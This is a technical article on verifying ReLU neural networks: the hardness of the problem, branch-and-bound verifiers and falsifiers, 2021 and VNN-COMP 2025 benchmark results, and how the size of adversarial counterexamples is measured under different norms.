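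The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph with nodes in k colours has one node of each colour such that all k are connected to each other. The network gets one input per colour, and the value of that input identifies a node. The nodes are numbered with values such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, chosen so that every pair has a different sum, which lets a neuron recognise a connection from the sum of two inputs. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph problem has a solution and never exceeds 5 otherwise, so a counterexample to "output at most 5" is a solution. Each new colour adds an input and multiplies the number of combinations to consider.

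Froese and colleagues also give an algorithm that lists all the linear regions of a deep network. For a network with n inputs and at most w neurons in each of h hidden layers, it takes time proportional to wʰⁿ times a polynomial in the size of the problem. They show that this is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. For ACAS Xu, with 50 neurons in each of six hidden layers, each added input multiplies wʰⁿ by 50⁶, or about 16 billion, and with all five inputs wʰⁿ is around 10⁵¹.

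Verification can be hard even with few inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that finding a positive output is NP-hard with one input if the number of layers can grow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that verification is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, if depth can grow. Their construction packs a long string of bits into one number, using only the base-4 digits 1 and 3, and reads off the digits one at a time. If the network is applied to its own output for an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some starting point eventually reaches a forbidden region. The construction relies on exact numbers, but a double-precision input can hold only about 26 such digits, so these proofs apply more to idealised networks than to networks running on a computer.

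These results all concern the hardest networks of a given size, which the proofs deliberately construct. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy, or its difficulty may grow with n more slowly than the worst-case rate. The running example is easy for every n, and if a specification fails on half the input region, finding a counterexample takes two random samples on average, however complicated the network. Real verifiers also avoid listing most regions, because a single bound can rule out millions at once. In tests by Li, Song and Li on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, α,β-CROWN with a standard rule for choosing neurons needed a median of 5 branches but a mean of 33,533. A few instances need far more branches than the rest, and the theory gives no way to predict which ones.

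### What α,β-CROWN actually runs

α,β-CROWN doesn't start with a proof attempt. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues recommend for control problems, the steps are:

1. Run PGD on the violation margin from a large batch of starting points. If any of them reaches a counterexample, report it and stop.
2. Compute bounds once for the whole region, without splitting. If they prove the specification, stop.
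3. Split the input region repeatedly, bound each part and search the parts that remain for counterexamples, until every part is proved, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

If α,β-CROWN's first step, a PGD attack, succeeds, the counterexample comes from an ordinary falsifier, without the use of bounds. The search inside branch and bound can also produce counterexamples that way. NeuralSAT also runs a quick random attack early. A study that compares counterexamples from PGD and α,β-CROWN may therefore be comparing PGD with PGD, unless it records which step found each one.

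Later searches have an advantage over the first because the bounds have already removed parts of the region. In the running example with ten inputs, suppose the verifier never tests the corner. It starts by splitting the first input's range in half. In the lower half, that input's shortfall is at least 0.5, so the output is 0 and the verifier has proved that half. Doing the same for the other nine inputs leaves the box where every input is between 0.5 and 1. Another round of halving removes everything below 0.75, since a shortfall of 0.25 limits the output to 0.25. After these 20 splits, a single box remains. About one starting point in 3,600 in that box has a slope for PGD to follow, compared with one in 3.7 billion in the original region.

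The verifier had to bound only 41 boxes here because it proved one half after every split. When it can prove neither half, the number of boxes doubles with each round. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, which covers about 15 doublings, but a billion boxes would still take tens of thousands of batches.

### Steering branch and bound towards counterexamples

A proof has to deal with every part, so the order in which the verifier visits them makes little difference. A counterexample ends the search at once, so there the order can save a lot of work. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, built a verifier called Oliva on this idea. Plain branch and bound takes the parts in the order they were created. Oliva gives each unresolved part a score between 0 and 1,

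½ · (number of neurons fixed so far / all neurons) + ½ · (bound on this part / worst bound so far),

and continues with the highest. Both terms measure suspicion. If many neurons are already fixed, the approximation is fairly accurate, so a failure to prove the part is more likely to mean that a counterexample exists. A more negative bound means that the approximation breaks the specification by more.

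In a small example, plain branch and bound computes bounds for seven problems before it reaches a counterexample. The first split gives two parts, with bounds of −1.8 and −2. Oliva searches the part with the bound of −2 first and needs only five bounds. A second version of Oliva sometimes picks at random a part that its score rates as less likely to contain a counterexample, in case the score is misleading. It does this less often as the search continues.

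Zhang, Bandara and colleagues tested both versions on 690 local robustness problems for five image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The published counts add up to 539 problems solved by the greedy version, 276 by plain branch and bound, 307 by α,β-CROWN and 343 by NeuralSAT. The largest speed-ups over plain branch and bound were 25-fold on handwritten digits and 80-fold on CIFAR-10 photographs.

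Those two figures are the best cases. The median speed-up was about 2.2, and on one problem the greedy version was about 50 times slower. The gains came from problems with counterexamples. On specifications that hold, Oliva took about as long as plain branch and bound, as expected. The choice of problems also favoured a method that reorders splits, because the developers adjusted the size of each input region until plain branch and bound had to split at least once. This probably removed most counterexamples that a quick attack would find. The tests also ran on an eight-core processor, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it gets much of its speed from graphics hardware.

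Li, Song and Li's method, DRG-BaB, changes how the verifier chooses which neuron to split, using the spurious counterexample. It takes the input where the linear bound is worst, which is always a corner of the box and is given by the signs of the coefficients. If the network breaks the specification at that input, the search ends. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits the neuron whose straight-line bound was furthest from its actual output at that input.

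They illustrate this with two neurons of equal weight. Neuron A ranges from −2 to 18 and has the value 8 at the spurious counterexample. The line above its ReLU gives 9 there, a gap of 1. Neuron B ranges from −4 to 4 and has the value 0, where its line gives 2, a gap of 2. A rule that prefers wide ranges would split A, but DRG-BaB splits B because its gap is larger. The score multiplies each neuron's gap by its coefficient in the bound. It counts only lines above the ReLU, because the verifier can already adjust the lines below by changing α.

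Li, Song and Li implemented the rule in α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, an established rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bounds. The table shows means per problem.

| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, DRG-BaB | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, DRG-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 40.7 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 25.2 | 30.9 |
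| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 8.5 | 9.6 |

Cutting the average from 1,699 branches to 8 saved less than three seconds, and the median under the old rule was already one branch. A few hard problems determine these averages, and on the Wide network the new method did worse on them.

A side experiment by Li, Song and Li better shows why gradient search and bounding behave so differently. When they replaced the coefficients of the linear bound with the network's actual gradient at the same input, the mean number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to more than 300,000. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero, as in the flat part of the running example, so a rule based on gradients misses it even if its bound is what prevents the proof.

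### Reducing the dimension first

If cost grows with the number of inputs, it makes sense to look for a way to reduce that number before splitting. Sometimes the reduction is exact. The network used above to illustrate splitting depends only on the average of its inputs, so a network with the single input z, ranging from 0 to 1, has the same outputs. More generally, if the first layer has 50 neurons, a 40,000-pixel image affects the output only through 50 weighted sums. A verifier can treat those sums as the inputs, although the values they can take together usually form a slanted, many-sided region rather than a box.

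More often, a reduction keeps only a slice of the input region. The most extreme slice is a straight line from one input a to another input b. Every point on it has the form a + t(b − a), so the network becomes a function of the single number t, and a program can work out that function exactly:

1. Start with the whole segment, from t = 0 to t = 1, as one piece.
2. At each layer, work out every neuron's value before the ReLU. On each piece this value is linear in t, so its values at the two ends determine the rest.
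3. Cut the piece wherever one of these values crosses zero, then apply the ReLUs and go on to the next layer.
4. After the last layer, the output is linear on every piece, so solve for the values of t that break the specification.

In the running example with ten inputs, every input equals t along the line from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner. The neuron's value before the ReLU is 10t − 9.5, which crosses zero at t = 0.95. The output is 0 up to that point and then rises with slope 10, passing 0.3 at t = 0.98. The counterexamples on this line are exactly the points with t above 0.98. Random sampling along the line also finds a counterexample quickly, but it doesn't show exactly where they begin.

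The number of inputs matters only in the first layer, where the program computes the weighted sums for the two endpoints. Doubling the inputs doubles the work in that step and doesn't change the rest. Depth can add more work. One hidden layer with N neurons cuts the line into at most N + 1 pieces, but later layers can cut each piece again. For example, 2 · ReLU(z) − 4 · ReLU(z − 0.5) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length, which doubles the number of pieces. Twenty such layers use 40 neurons and produce about a million pieces, so a problem with only one input can still be hard. For ACAS Xu, the worst-case bound of Froese and colleagues is about 16 billion pieces along a line, compared with 10⁵¹ for the full input space.

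A proof obtained this way covers only the line. In the earlier variant where half of the inputs enter as 1 − xᵢ, the exact method proves that the diagonal contains no counterexample, but another corner still does.

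## Measured times to a counterexample as networks take more inputs

Search times on networks trained for a particular task have to be measured, because worst-case results can't be used to predict them. However, the large published comparisons vary the number of inputs together with the network, the specification and the time limit.

### Six falsifiers and five verifiers in 2021

Shriver and colleagues tested their rewriting tool DNNF on problems with between 5 and 40,000 inputs. They ran six falsifiers, which were the random mutator TensorFuzz and five gradient attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, PGD and an early attack built on the optimiser L-BFGS). PGD restarted until it found a counterexample or ran out of time, while the other four gradient attacks ran once because they have no random element. Every job had one hour, eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

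The verifiers were Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify, plus ReluDiff for equivalence specifications. None of the five entered the 2025 competition, so the verifier results are mainly of historical interest.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. Shriver and colleagues removed the problems known to have no counterexample, which left 37. Verifiers did well on these, and Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers, although the falsifiers found three counterexamples that the verifiers missed. The next table gives the number of counterexamples found on three benchmarks with more inputs.

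| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | All verifiers | All falsifiers | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DAVE (steering a car) | 30,000 | 100 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 73 |
| DroNet (steering a drone) | 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

None of the verifiers could analyse DroNet, because they didn't support its residual connections. Their zero on that network is unrelated to search time, so it isn't evidence that verifiers fall behind as the number of inputs rises. They also couldn't run on a fourth benchmark, 291 equivalence problems with 3,072 inputs, because it joins two networks into one.

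FGSM found 69 of the 82 counterexamples on DAVE with a single gradient step each, which fits the earlier calculation for linear margins.

TensorFuzz had been the best falsifier on ACAS Xu, yet it found no counterexamples on DAVE. Its results don't simply worsen as the number of inputs grows, however, because it solved all 20 MNIST problems. The MNIST specifications require that, for every possible image, the scores of digits a and b are closer to each other than either is to the score of digit c. If the three scores behaved like interchangeable random numbers, a and b would be the closest pair at only a third of all inputs. Two thirds of the input cube would be counterexamples, and random search would need 1.5 queries on average. Real scores aren't interchangeable, but the violating share is probably large. Each DAVE specification covers only a region around one image, where a network trained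 to steer should mostly satisfy it.

Across all benchmarks and falsifiers, the median time to a counterexample was 16 seconds. This median covers only successful searches, so it excludes TensorFuzz's failures on DAVE, for example. The number of problems solved within the hour is a better guide, because a falsifier can have a low median time on a benchmark where it nearly always fails.

### The same inputs with eight times the neurons

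The DAVE benchmark consists of 50 specifications, each applied to two networks. One has about eight times as many neurons as the other, and both take 30,000 inputs.

Neurify found all 33 of the verifiers' counterexamples, all on the small network. It reached the time limit on the other 17 problems for that network, and on the large network it ran out of memory before finding any. ERAN finished its analysis on the small network without proving any specification, and reached the time limit on 34 of the 50 problems for the large one. Both networks take the same number of inputs, so that number can't explain the differences between their results. Neurify could find counterexamples within an hour for a network with 30,000 inputs if the network was small enough.

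The falsifiers' median time rose only from 20.2 seconds on the small network to 20.7 on the large one. Both networks take the same number of inputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether attacks slow down as the input grows.

The comparison has weaknesses even as evidence about neurons. A gradient should take noticeably longer to compute on the larger network, so a rise of only 2.5% in the median suggests that most of the 20 seconds went on something else. The measured time includes rewriting the specification, and presumably loading the network and starting the attack. The two medians also come from different sets of successes. DeepFool found 44 counterexamples on the small network and none on the large one, so only the small network's median includes its times. It may have found none on the large network because Shriver and colleagues left it at its default settings.

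### Counterexamples found in the 2025 competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Seven tools completed VNN-COMP 2025, which had 25 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report how many violated specifications each tool found a counterexample for within the time limit.

The table shows these counts by effective input dimension for four of the tools. PyRAT is a verifier from the French research institute CEA List. NNV first tries a fixed number of random samples, and SobolBox is the falsifier built on evenly spread samples. A dash means the published results have no entry for the tool.

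| Benchmark | Effective inputs | Time limit (s) | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | ≤ 675 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 116 | 47 | 46 | 39 | 43 |
| cGAN | 5 | ≤ 1,029 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 20 | 647 | 647 | 176 | 215 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | ≤ 216 | 50 | 50 | 16 | 10 |
| Collins RUL | 400 to 800 | ≤ 348 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 15 |
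| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | ≤ 120 | 131 | 128 | 57 | – |
| CIFAR100 | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 25 | 0 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 100 | 38 | 35 | 1 | – |
| VGGNet16 | up to 150,000 | ≤ 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | ≤ 3,600 | 6 | 6 | – | – |

The time limits are upper bounds on the time a tool took to find a counterexample. If α,β-CROWN solved 38 violated problems on TinyImageNet, it took less than about 100 seconds on each. Where the competition report gives no limit, the table shows the longest average limit the rules permit, since the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers adjust the limits for each tool's start-up time.

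α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all six Collins Aerospace problems, with 1.2 million effective inputs, and so did PyRAT. On another benchmark, which uses traffic-sign images of up to about 12,000 numbers, α,β-CROWN broke 43 of 45 specifications within 480 seconds each. That result is a little surprising, because those networks round intermediate values to 1 or −1. Such a step has zero slope almost everywhere, so plain gradient search should have nothing to follow.

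A large number of inputs therefore does not in itself prevent tools from finding a counterexample within minutes, or within an hour at most. The scores don't show whether the time grows with the number of inputs within those limits, because a counterexample found after one second counts the same as one found after 99. In 2025 the organisers also gave no bonus for speed, so teams had little reason to make their tools faster once they met the limit.

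The competition publishes running times for individual problems, but on easy problems these mostly measure how long the program takes to start. On the first ACAS Xu problems in the list, all of which hold, α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds, including 6.0 seconds to start, and nnenum took under 2 seconds, including 0.9 to start. NNV takes 14.2 seconds to start. Anyone comparing times between a five-input and a 3,000-input benchmark has to subtract these start-up times first. The teams also chose different machines. PyRAT and SobolBox ran on 64 processor cores without a graphics card, and α,β-CROWN on 32 cores with one.

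### Sampling at five inputs, thirty and several thousand

SobolBox and NNV did find fewer counterexamples relative to α,β-CROWN as the number of inputs grew. On the five regular benchmarks with at most six inputs, α,β-CROWN found 83 counterexamples, SobolBox 77 and NNV 71. On safeNLP, with 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN found 647, SobolBox a third of that number and NNV 27%. SobolBox entered no benchmark with more than about 800 effective inputs, but NNV entered four regular benchmarks with more than 3,000 in every problem (CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, a malware classifier and a set of indoor scenes). On those four, α,β-CROWN found 91 counterexamples, PyRAT 81 and NNV 7.

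Network size can't explain the drop between ACAS Xu and safeNLP, because the safeNLP networks are smaller. They have about 4,000 parameters and one hidden layer, while those of ACAS Xu have 13,000 parameters and six. The number of inputs is the obvious possible cause, since a fixed number of samples covers 30 dimensions far more thinly than five. Two other differences could also contribute. The safeNLP problems have a time limit of 20 seconds instead of 116, and their developers trained the networks to resist PGD, which probably leaves smaller violating regions.

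SobolBox did worse on safeNLP than its 215 counterexamples suggest, because it reports that a specification holds when its search finds no counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance for rounding error when they reran each counterexample, and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, SobolBox wrongly reported that 403 of the 647 violated specifications hold, and gave no answer on 29. The strict scoring counted only 21 of its answers as errors and credited it with 795 correct proofs. If α,β-CROWN's 647 counterexamples are real, at most 433 of the benchmark's 1,080 specifications can hold, so the figure of 795 must be wrong. SobolBox came last under both rules, with 593 points against α,β-CROWN's 1,567 in the strict version.

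NNV had a similar problem on CIFAR100. For large inputs it can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and it reported that 190 of the 200 specifications hold. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's 190 reports were false. NNV ranked first on this benchmark under the strict scoring and received zero under the tolerant scoring.

The Collins RUL networks, which predict when aircraft parts will wear out, take 400 to 800 inputs, but the benchmark's robustness specifications let only 2 to 16 of them vary. Those problems are therefore close to ACAS Xu in the number of inputs a search can change. NNV found all 23 of the benchmark's counterexamples and SobolBox found 15. These results seem to break the pattern only if problems are compared by full input size, which appears to be the figure in the competition's overview.

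### How the organisers' choice of problems affects the counts

The number of violated problems in a benchmark depends mostly on which problems its builders chose to include. For CIFAR100, the developers of α,β-CROWN drew random test images, removed those that a simple bound could already prove, and kept about 18% with known adversarial examples so that false proofs would show up. They did much the same for TinyImageNet. An attack had presumably already found these adversarial examples, so a tool that starts with a good attack should find them again. For their benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, they removed nearly everything that the PGD attack could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and no tool found a counterexample in that benchmark.

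Power-grid researchers tuned a set of problems with 22 to 402 effective inputs, adjusting the permitted changes in electricity demand and the size of error that counts as a violation, until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. α,β-CROWN still found five counterexamples, and SobolBox and PyRAT found three each. Because PGD failed as a result of this tuning, these problems would distort a plot of attack success against the number of inputs.

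A single benchmark can also account for most of the counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 1,082 in the regular track, and 60% of them came from safeNLP, whose networks take 30 inputs. An average time over all counterexamples would therefore mostly reflect networks of that size.

Problems that no tool settled were not counted as violated. α,β-CROWN left 71 CIFAR100, 25 TinyImageNet and 27 CORA problems unanswered, but none on ACAS Xu or safeNLP. Some of the unanswered problems may have counterexamples that take hours to find. If so, omitting them makes the benchmarks with thousands of inputs look easier than they are.

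### Changing the number of inputs and little else

Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021) ran a cleaner experiment in *Fast BATLLNN* by generating networks to order. They used the two-level lattice networks whose complexity bound was given earlier. Such a network has N linear functions arranged in M groups, which may overlap. It takes the minimum of each group and outputs the largest of these minima. The running example is a tiny network of this kind, because ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) has two linear functions, z and 0, each in its own group.

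Their verifier uses this structure, and its running time depends on the direction of the inequality in the specification. If the specification is "the output is at most b", a counterexample exists if all the functions in some group can exceed b at the same input. Checking a group means solving a set of linear inequalities, which a standard linear program can do even when there are many inputs. With 64 groups, the verifier needs 64 such programs, plus at most 64 more per group to deal with ties. In the running example with b = 0.3, the first program checks whether z can exceed 0.3, and evaluating z at the all-ones corner settles this for any n.

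For the property "the output is at least a", a counterexample must have at least one function below a in every group. With 64 groups of about 32 functions each, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ ways to pick one function per group. Instead of trying them all, Fast BATLLNN searches the regions formed when the N boundaries "function i equals a" divide the input space, and stops at the first region where every group has a function below a. With 64 functions, there can be up to 2,081 regions for two inputs, 8.3 million for five, 1.8 × 10¹¹ for ten and 6.5 × 10¹⁸ for 30. So for the same network, reversing the inequality moves the number of inputs into the exponent of the worst-case cost.

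Ferlez and colleagues then varied n from 1 to 30 while keeping 64 functions and 64 groups. For each size they generated 20 random networks with inputs between −2 and 2, gave each network its own random specification, and allowed 300 seconds on 32 processor cores. No run timed out. The median time rose with n, but the fastest and slowest times grew very slowly, far more slowly than one would expect from the region counts. They suspect that beyond some size their generator produces networks that need about the same number of steps on average.

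A second experiment fixed n at 15 and increased the number of linear functions from 16 to 512. This time some problems timed out, generally more often for larger networks. For these networks, adding linear functions caused more timeouts than adding inputs.

General verifiers can fail even on networks with two inputs. On 240 lattice networks of this size, Fast BATLLNN finished all the problems in 17 seconds, while nnenum solved 193, PeregriNN 186 and the version of α,β-CROWN available at the time 153. The general tools were at a disadvantage because they could only read the networks in a padded form with many useless connections. Networks of this kind make up TLLVerifyBench in the competition, where α,β-CROWN solved all 32 problems by 2025. Both nnenum and NNV found all 17 counterexamples, but nnenum proved only one of the 15 specifications that hold and NNV proved none. Finding a counterexample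 only required a good guess at a point in a square, while proving a specification meant analyzing a network with up to 67 million parameters.

The times for 1 to 30 inputs mix proofs with counterexamples, and Ferlez and colleagues don't separate them, but how they made the specifications suggests rough proportions. They ran each network on 10,000 random inputs, symmetrically doubled the range between the smallest and largest output, and picked a random threshold from the doubled range. They chose by coin toss whether the output had to stay above or below the threshold. The threshold should fall inside the original range half the time, and the specification is then false in either direction. If it falls outside, one of the two directions is false at every sampled input. About three quarters of the specifications should therefore have counterexamples, though in TLLVerifyBench, which Ferlez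 built in much the same way, the share was 17 out of 32.

In nearly all of the violated cases, therefore, at least one of the 10,000 samples was already a counterexample. Uniform sampling would have found one within several thousand queries at any n, because the threshold depends on the outputs that sampling can reach. Such an experiment can measure how a verifier's time grows with n, but it can't show sampling performing poorly.

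If we apply the same recipe to the running example with ten inputs, all 10,000 samples almost certainly give an output of 0, so the range has no width and the threshold is 0. If the coin flip then gives "at most 0", the specification is false, but only one point in 3.7 billion is a counterexample.

How the time to find a counterexample changes with n depends on how the specification changes as inputs are added. If the threshold is set so that one random input vector in 100 violates the specification, sampling takes 100 queries on average for every n. In the running example, no such threshold exists beyond three inputs, because fewer than one input vector in 100 gives any output above 0. Another option is to fix how far each input may move, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with their enlarged photographs. They measured PGD's success rate, which was higher on larger images, but not its running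 time. If each attempt has the same number of steps, the higher success rate means fewer attempts per counterexample, but each attempt takes longer on a larger image, so the total time could rise or fall.

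## How large the counterexamples are

The verification competition counts a counterexample right beside a known input the same as one at the far edge of the permitted region, but the two are very different to an engineer deciding whether a fault matters. However, a counterexample's size can be measured in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

### Distance, count, depth and extent

A counterexample's distance from a reference input depends on the norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single input, the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A cruder measure counts how many inputs changed. Depth is how far the violation margin, which is computed from the output, falls below zero. Extent is the volume of the surrounding set of counterexamples, or that volume as a share of the permitted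 region.

Here are three counterexamples to the running example with two inputs, measured from the reference (0.5, 0.5):

| Counterexample | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Inputs changed | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.901, 0.901) | 0.401 | 0.567 | 2 | 0.002 |
| (1, 0.81) | 0.5 | 0.588 | 2 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.707 | 2 | 0.2 |

In the maximum norm, (1, 0.81) is as far from the reference as the corner, but it barely breaks the specification. All three points lie in the same triangle of area 0.02, so they have the same extent. Each of them changes both inputs. For any n, a counterexample must change all n inputs from this reference, because a single unchanged input has a shortfall of 0.5, which exceeds the total allowance of 0.2.

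The nearest counterexamples are always shallow, because if the network is continuous and a point breaks the specification by a clear amount, a point slightly closer to the reference breaks it too. Strictly speaking, the running example has no nearest counterexample, because violations exist at every maximum-norm distance just above 0.4 but not at 0.4 itself. Programs that look for the minimum distance avoid this problem by counting a tie as a violation.

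### The norm decides what extra inputs do

A change of e in each of n inputs has a maximum norm of e, a Euclidean norm of e√n and an L1 norm of en. For a 784-pixel image, where √n is 28, three possible changes compare as follows:

| Change | Maximum | Euclidean | L1 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 | 784 |
| 25 pixels by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
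| one pixel by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole image is the smallest of the three by the maximum norm and the largest by every other measure.

The earlier result that a linear margin with weights of ±1/√n gets easier to break as inputs are added depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, the smallest change that brings the margin from 1 to 0 has size 1/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The smallest change is 1 for every n in the Euclidean norm, and √n in the L1 norm, so in the L1 norm the margin gets harder to break. In the running example with the reference at the centre of the cube, going from five inputs to 100 increases the distance to the nearest counterexamples only from 0.46 to 0.498 in the maximum norm, but from 1.03 to 4.98 in the Euclidean norm.

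Trained networks show some of this effect. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) describes networks that classify pictures of clothing from a selected subset of the pixels. In a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, cutting the inputs from 784 to 50 reduced accuracy by less than 10% and raised the minimum distance to a counterexample, measured in the maximum norm and averaged over 100 test images, by almost 90%. The 1/√n rule predicts that the distance would quadruple, but it doesn't allow for the selection, which presumably kept the most influential pixels.

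Converting a proof from one norm to another also weakens the guarantee more as n grows. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses a general rule by which a proof that no counterexample lies within a Euclidean distance of 1 also rules out counterexamples that change every input by up to 1/√n. This limit is 0.036 for a 784-pixel image. For the 150,528 inputs of VGGNet16 it is 0.0026, less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

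The choice of norm also affects what the smallest counterexample looks like. Under the maximum norm, once one pixel has moved by e, moving all the others by e doesn't increase the distance, so the change spreads over the whole image. Under the L1 norm, every change adds to the distance, so the change is concentrated on the few pixels with the steepest slopes. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) shows both kinds for one handwritten 9, altered so that the network mistakes it for a 4. It also points out that L1 sizes mean little without n. For example, an L1 distance of 5, spread evenly over a digit image, is about 0.006 per pixel.

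When the size of a counterexample is measured by how many inputs change, the number of input sets to search grows combinatorially. In a 784-pixel digit image, there are 80 million ways to pick three pixels and 2.4 trillion ways to pick five. *FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch and bound to specifications of this kind. The search is smaller if only certain pixels may change together. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) divides the pixels into groups of four and lets an attacker change one group. A 784-pixel image has 196 such groups, compared with 15.6 billion possible sets of four pixels.

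### A verifier doesn't look for the smallest one

An exact verifier does not necessarily return the smallest counterexample. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states the standard problem as minimising the margin within a fixed region, so distance serves only as a limit. A verifier that solved this problem completely would return the input with the lowest margin, but in practice it stops at the first violation it finds.

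In the running example with n = 2, bounding the whole square leads to the corner (1, 1). Its maximum-norm distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5, the largest the specification allows, although violations exist at distances just above 0.4. In general, a linear bound takes its worst value at a corner of the box, and if the reference is the centre of the box, every corner is at the full permitted distance. The size of such a counterexample therefore reflects the size of the region in the specification. PGD also tends to find distant counterexamples, because its sign steps push inputs to their limits. DeepFool aims for the boundary and would stop just past (0.9, 0.9).

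An early experiment supports this. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared DLV, a search based on verification, with two attacks on 500 images, at settings where all three succeeded on at least 97%. In both L1 and Euclidean distance, DLV's counterexamples were on average closer to the original images than those of the one-step attack FGSM, but further away than those of JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels at a time.

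### Proving that nothing is closer

To establish the minimum distance, a program needs a counterexample at some distance and a proof that none lies closer. A complete verifier can supply both if it is run repeatedly with different distances. A binary search starts with the range from 0 to the distance of any known counterexample and runs the verifier on the midpoint. A proof raises the lower end of the range to the midpoint, and a counterexample lowers the upper end.

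In the running example, the range is initially 0 to 0.5. The verifier returns proofs at 0.25 and 0.375, then counterexamples at 0.4375 and 0.40625. After nine runs, five of which return proofs, the minimum must lie between 0.3994 and 0.4004.

The number of runs is at most the base-2 logarithm of the starting range divided by the precision, rounded up. The input dimension affects it only through the starting range. From the centre of a 784-pixel image, the farthest permitted point is 0.5 away in the maximum norm, 14 in the Euclidean norm and 392 in the L1 norm, so a precision of 0.001 takes at most 9, 14 or 19 runs. The search may need fewer runs, because the verifier may return a counterexample closer than the midpoint, and the search can then continue from that distance.

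Runs near the minimum are usually the hard ones. Just below it, the worst permitted input almost breaks the specification, so a proof needs very tight bounds. If such a run times out, a real counterexample still supports the upper end of the search range and a proof still supports the lower end, but the run hasn't narrowed the gap between them. A falsifier can lower the upper end by finding a smaller counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't raise the lower end.

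An exact optimiser finds the minimum in a single run by treating distance as the quantity to minimise. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each undecided ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the value z before the ReLU lies between l and u, they describe the output y by four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

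When a is 0, the constraints force y to be 0, and when a is 1, they force y to equal z. A mixed-integer solver branches on these variables and solves a linear problem in each branch. The running example has one such variable. With a = 0, the output is 0, so no violation is possible. With a = 1, a violation requires the inputs to add up to at least 1.8, if ties count as violations. The nearest such point in the maximum norm is (0.9, 0.9), at a distance of 0.4. There are only these two cases for any n.

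Measuring distance with the maximum norm also takes one extra variable, and the L1 norm takes one per input. These variables are continuous, so the solver doesn't have to branch on them. The Euclidean norm needs no extra variables but makes the objective quadratic. Finding the minimum distance is still harder than checking a small fixed region, because the solver starts with the whole input range, which gives it loose bounds. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* reports that only its smaller digit classifiers were manageable for this task.

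### Attack distances against proved minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to measure how much further an attack's counterexamples are from the original input than the closest possible one. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which, unlike PGD, minimises the distance plus a penalty for not reaching the wanted class. They targeted each of the nine wrong labels for ten handwritten digits, giving 90 cases. Starting from the attack's counterexample, they used Reluplex in a binary search for the minimum distance, to a precision of 0.001. The network had three hidden layers of 24 neurons, and they also tested an adversarially trained version. The table covers only the cases where Reluplex finished.

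| Training and norm | Finished | Attack distance | Proved minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, maximum | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In the last row, the average distance falls by about 1%, while the average improvement is 6.3%. The improvement percentages are presumably averaged over individual cases, so a few close counterexamples with large relative gains would explain the difference.

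In many cases the gap was much larger than average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. Starting with a random step barely helped, but starting with one small step towards the proved minimum let the attack find it. These failures tended to occur for several target labels of the same image.

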